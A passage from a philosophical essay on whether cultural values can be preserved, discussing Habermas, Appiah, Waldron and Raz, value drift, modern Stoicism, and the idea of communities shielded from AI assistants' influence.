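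Habermas, in the same volume, objected to Taylor's idea of maintaining distinctness "not just now but forever". "The ecological perspective on species conservation cannot be transferred to cultures," he wrote. His argument runs:

1. A culture lasts by convincing each new generation to take it up and continue it.
2. People who know about alternatives can make a tradition their own only if they are free to reject it.
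3. A guarantee that the culture will survive would take that freedom away.
4. Therefore, the guarantee would remove what the culture needs in order to last.

Conservationists can try to guarantee the survival of gorillas without this difficulty, because gorillas do not have to be convinced of anything to remain gorillas.

Habermas makes a moral objection and also predicts that the pace of modern life will break up every way of life that stays still. The prediction is the weaker part, since parents and rulers have kept customs going for centuries by punishing people who dropped them. But he limits it to cultures that have become "reflexive", whose members can examine their traditions and compare them with others. He supports it with a handful of historical examples. Modernisation crushed many of the ways of life of early modern Europe, and nineteenth-century urban culture kept some of its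 features only by transforming itself. He regards fundamentalism as a modern movement that imitates a tradition after it has broken down.

Habermas extends the claim even to the Amish, citing the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Young Amish people decide whether to be baptised, usually around the age of 20, and by common estimates more than 80% choose to be. That fits his account of a tradition that convinces its heirs. But someone who left school at 14, and whose relatives are all Amish, has few other lives to choose from. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had heard from only one of the children.

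Habermas accepts subsidies and self-government for minority cultures and rejects only the promise that they will survive. He thinks indigenous peoples have special claims because a majority took over their country. He also thinks everyone should be able to grow up in an inherited culture without suffering discrimination for it, and then to continue it, change it or leave.

Quebec's experience suggests that laws can secure a language much more easily than the values that went with it. For earlier generations of French Canadians, *survivance* meant the survival of the Catholic faith as well as of French. Before the laws of the 1970s, most children of immigrants went to school in English, and now about nine in ten do so in French. In the same decades, most Quebeckers stopped going to Mass every week, and large families became rare.

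K. Anthony Appiah agreed with Taylor that states may pursue some collective goals, but he doubted that a culture's survival through indefinite future generations was one of them. He pointed out that paying unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on a South Pacific island would not satisfy French Canadians, because they want their own descendants to carry it on. One generation would then impose a form of life on the next, which Appiah compared to parents insisting on arranging a marriage that their daughter resists.

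Someone who wants hospitality to be available in a century need not care whose grandchildren practise it, so islanders could preserve it if they believed in it. But paid hosts would be taking in strangers for the money, and Raz says that people sustain a value only if they act from a belief that what they do is worthwhile. The founders would therefore have to find islanders who already believed in the duty, and would then face Taylor's problem with the islanders' children.

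Appiah thinks adults have to teach children some values rather than leave them to find their own, because children start without any. As children grow up, he wants the state to protect their autonomy, if necessary against their parents and churches. He accepts that a culture may survive if its members make it one that their descendants will want to keep.

In 1992 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a different argument against cultural preservation, in an article aimed largely at Kymlicka. He agreed that people's choices take their meaning from culture but denied that all the meanings must come from a single culture. He imagined a San Franciscan of Irish descent who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation. Waldron argued that preserving a culture often means picking a favourite snapshot of it and insisting that this version last, whatever changes around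 it. The zoos that breed honeyeaters and the revivers of Cornish both had to pick such a snapshot. Waldron's account is less convincing about where the San Franciscan's choices come from. She can learn to meditate because Buddhist communities, most of them much less mixed than her own, kept teaching it.

### When a changed value is still the same value

If people are free to revise a value, they may eventually turn it into a different one, and small steps make this hard to notice. Suppose the people of the valley consider 100 situations involving strangers, and each generation judges four of them differently from its parents. Every generation agrees with its parents about the other 96 and would say it has kept their duty. After 15 generations, people could disagree with the founders about as many as 60.

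Raz describes two ways in which a standard can drift without anyone noticing. People may come to like a variant of the usual form, which then becomes the new norm. Or the old practice may have allowed several equally good answers to a question, until one of them became widely accepted. He regards the second kind of change as relatively conservative. He does not offer a test for whether a revised value is still the same value, but his account suggests one. The value is the same if people have settled something that earlier holders left open, and new if they have reversed something that earlier holders treated as settled.

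Modern Stoicism is hard to judge by any such test. Zeno of Citium founded the original school in Athens in about 300 BCE. Stoics taught that virtue is the only real good, that health and wealth are worth preferring but aren't good, and that a divine reason orders everything. The school had faded by the end of the third century CE, and almost everything its founders wrote is lost, including some 700 books by Chrysippus, its leading theorist. Most of what survives comes from the Roman Stoics Seneca, Epictetus and the emperor Marcus Aurelius. Christian monks later used a version of Epictetus's handbook that replaced Socrates with St Paul.

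In recent decades a new movement has formed around these texts, with bestselling books, online courses and an annual conference. In *A New Stoicism* (1998), the philosopher Lawrence Becker kept virtue as the highest aim but dropped the divine order and argued from facts about human beings. William Irvine's *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009) recommends Stoic exercises, such as imagining losing what one has, mainly because they bring tranquillity. Other writers sell Stoicism as a way to get more done at work.

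No chain of teachers connects any of these people to the ancient school, so they cannot claim to be Stoics by descent. By the test drawn from Raz, Becker has a better claim than Irvine. Zeno's pupil Aristo of Chios dismissed physics, the branch of philosophy in which Stoics studied the divine order, and said that only ethics mattered. Most of the school disagreed with him, and some modern Stoics would reject Becker for the same reason. The ancient Stoics argued about whether physics mattered, but they did not seriously dispute that virtue comes first. A person who does the exercises for calm or better sales has probably adopted a different value under the old name.

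The American pilot James Stockdale may be the best evidence that a book can pass on the older value. A philosophy professor at Stanford gave him Epictetus's handbook a few years before he was shot down over North Vietnam in 1965. Stockdale was a prisoner for more than seven years, and his captors tortured him repeatedly. He said afterwards that he had relied on Epictetus's distinction between what is up to a person, such as his own conduct, and what is not. This is only one man's account of himself, and he had a teacher who knew the text and served in a navy that already prized endurance. His case still counts against the claim that people can never get a standard to act by from the writings of a school that has died out.

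Stoicism was also unusually easy to carry from one society to another. Epictetus, who had been a slave, and Marcus Aurelius, an emperor, both taught or wrote about how to bear whatever position one has. Counting coup, by contrast, required enemies, and a samurai's loyalty required a lord. Books alone will probably not be enough for people to recover values tied to particular roles, but people have a better chance with attitudes that suit almost any position. The duty to take in strangers is somewhere in between. A single household can practise it, but only if strangers come.

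### Keeping the chance to continue

The comparison works better if values are like recalcitrant seeds, such as acorns, which die when they dry out, so people conserve oaks mainly by growing them. Founders of a reserve could similarly try to protect people's chance to keep living by their values and revising them. The third premise would then claim only that people can protect communities where this happens, and the fourth that others can learn from those communities while they last.

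This version meets most of the objections. Members of the community can teach the judgement that records leave out and adapt a practice when circumstances change, as Plenty Coups did, and their children can refuse it. But the founders can't promise that any particular value will survive a century, or use the community as a fixed standard for measuring change.

A critic might say that this is no longer a reserve, since people in a free country can already live by their values and revise them. The founders would be adding only protection from AI's influence. Habermas might object even to that, because he thinks that cultures draw strength from exchanges with strangers, and an AI assistant could be one more stranger. Whether this objection holds depends on whether people can still turn the assistant down. Someone who has always asked it how to treat a guest may lack the independent judgement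 to disagree with it. Habermas's reasons for not locking children into a tradition are therefore also reasons for letting them learn to judge without an assistant, provided they find out about AI and can choose it as adults.

A value can last a long time even if each generation is free to drop it, provided enough communities hold it. If each generation of a community has a 70% chance of carrying the value on, the community has a 24% chance of still holding it after four generations, or about a century (0.7⁴). With ten communities that choose independently, the chance that at least one still holds it is about 94%. That figure depends on the communities choosing independently, and if the young people in all ten turn to the same few AI assistants, they may give up the value for the same reason and at about the same time.
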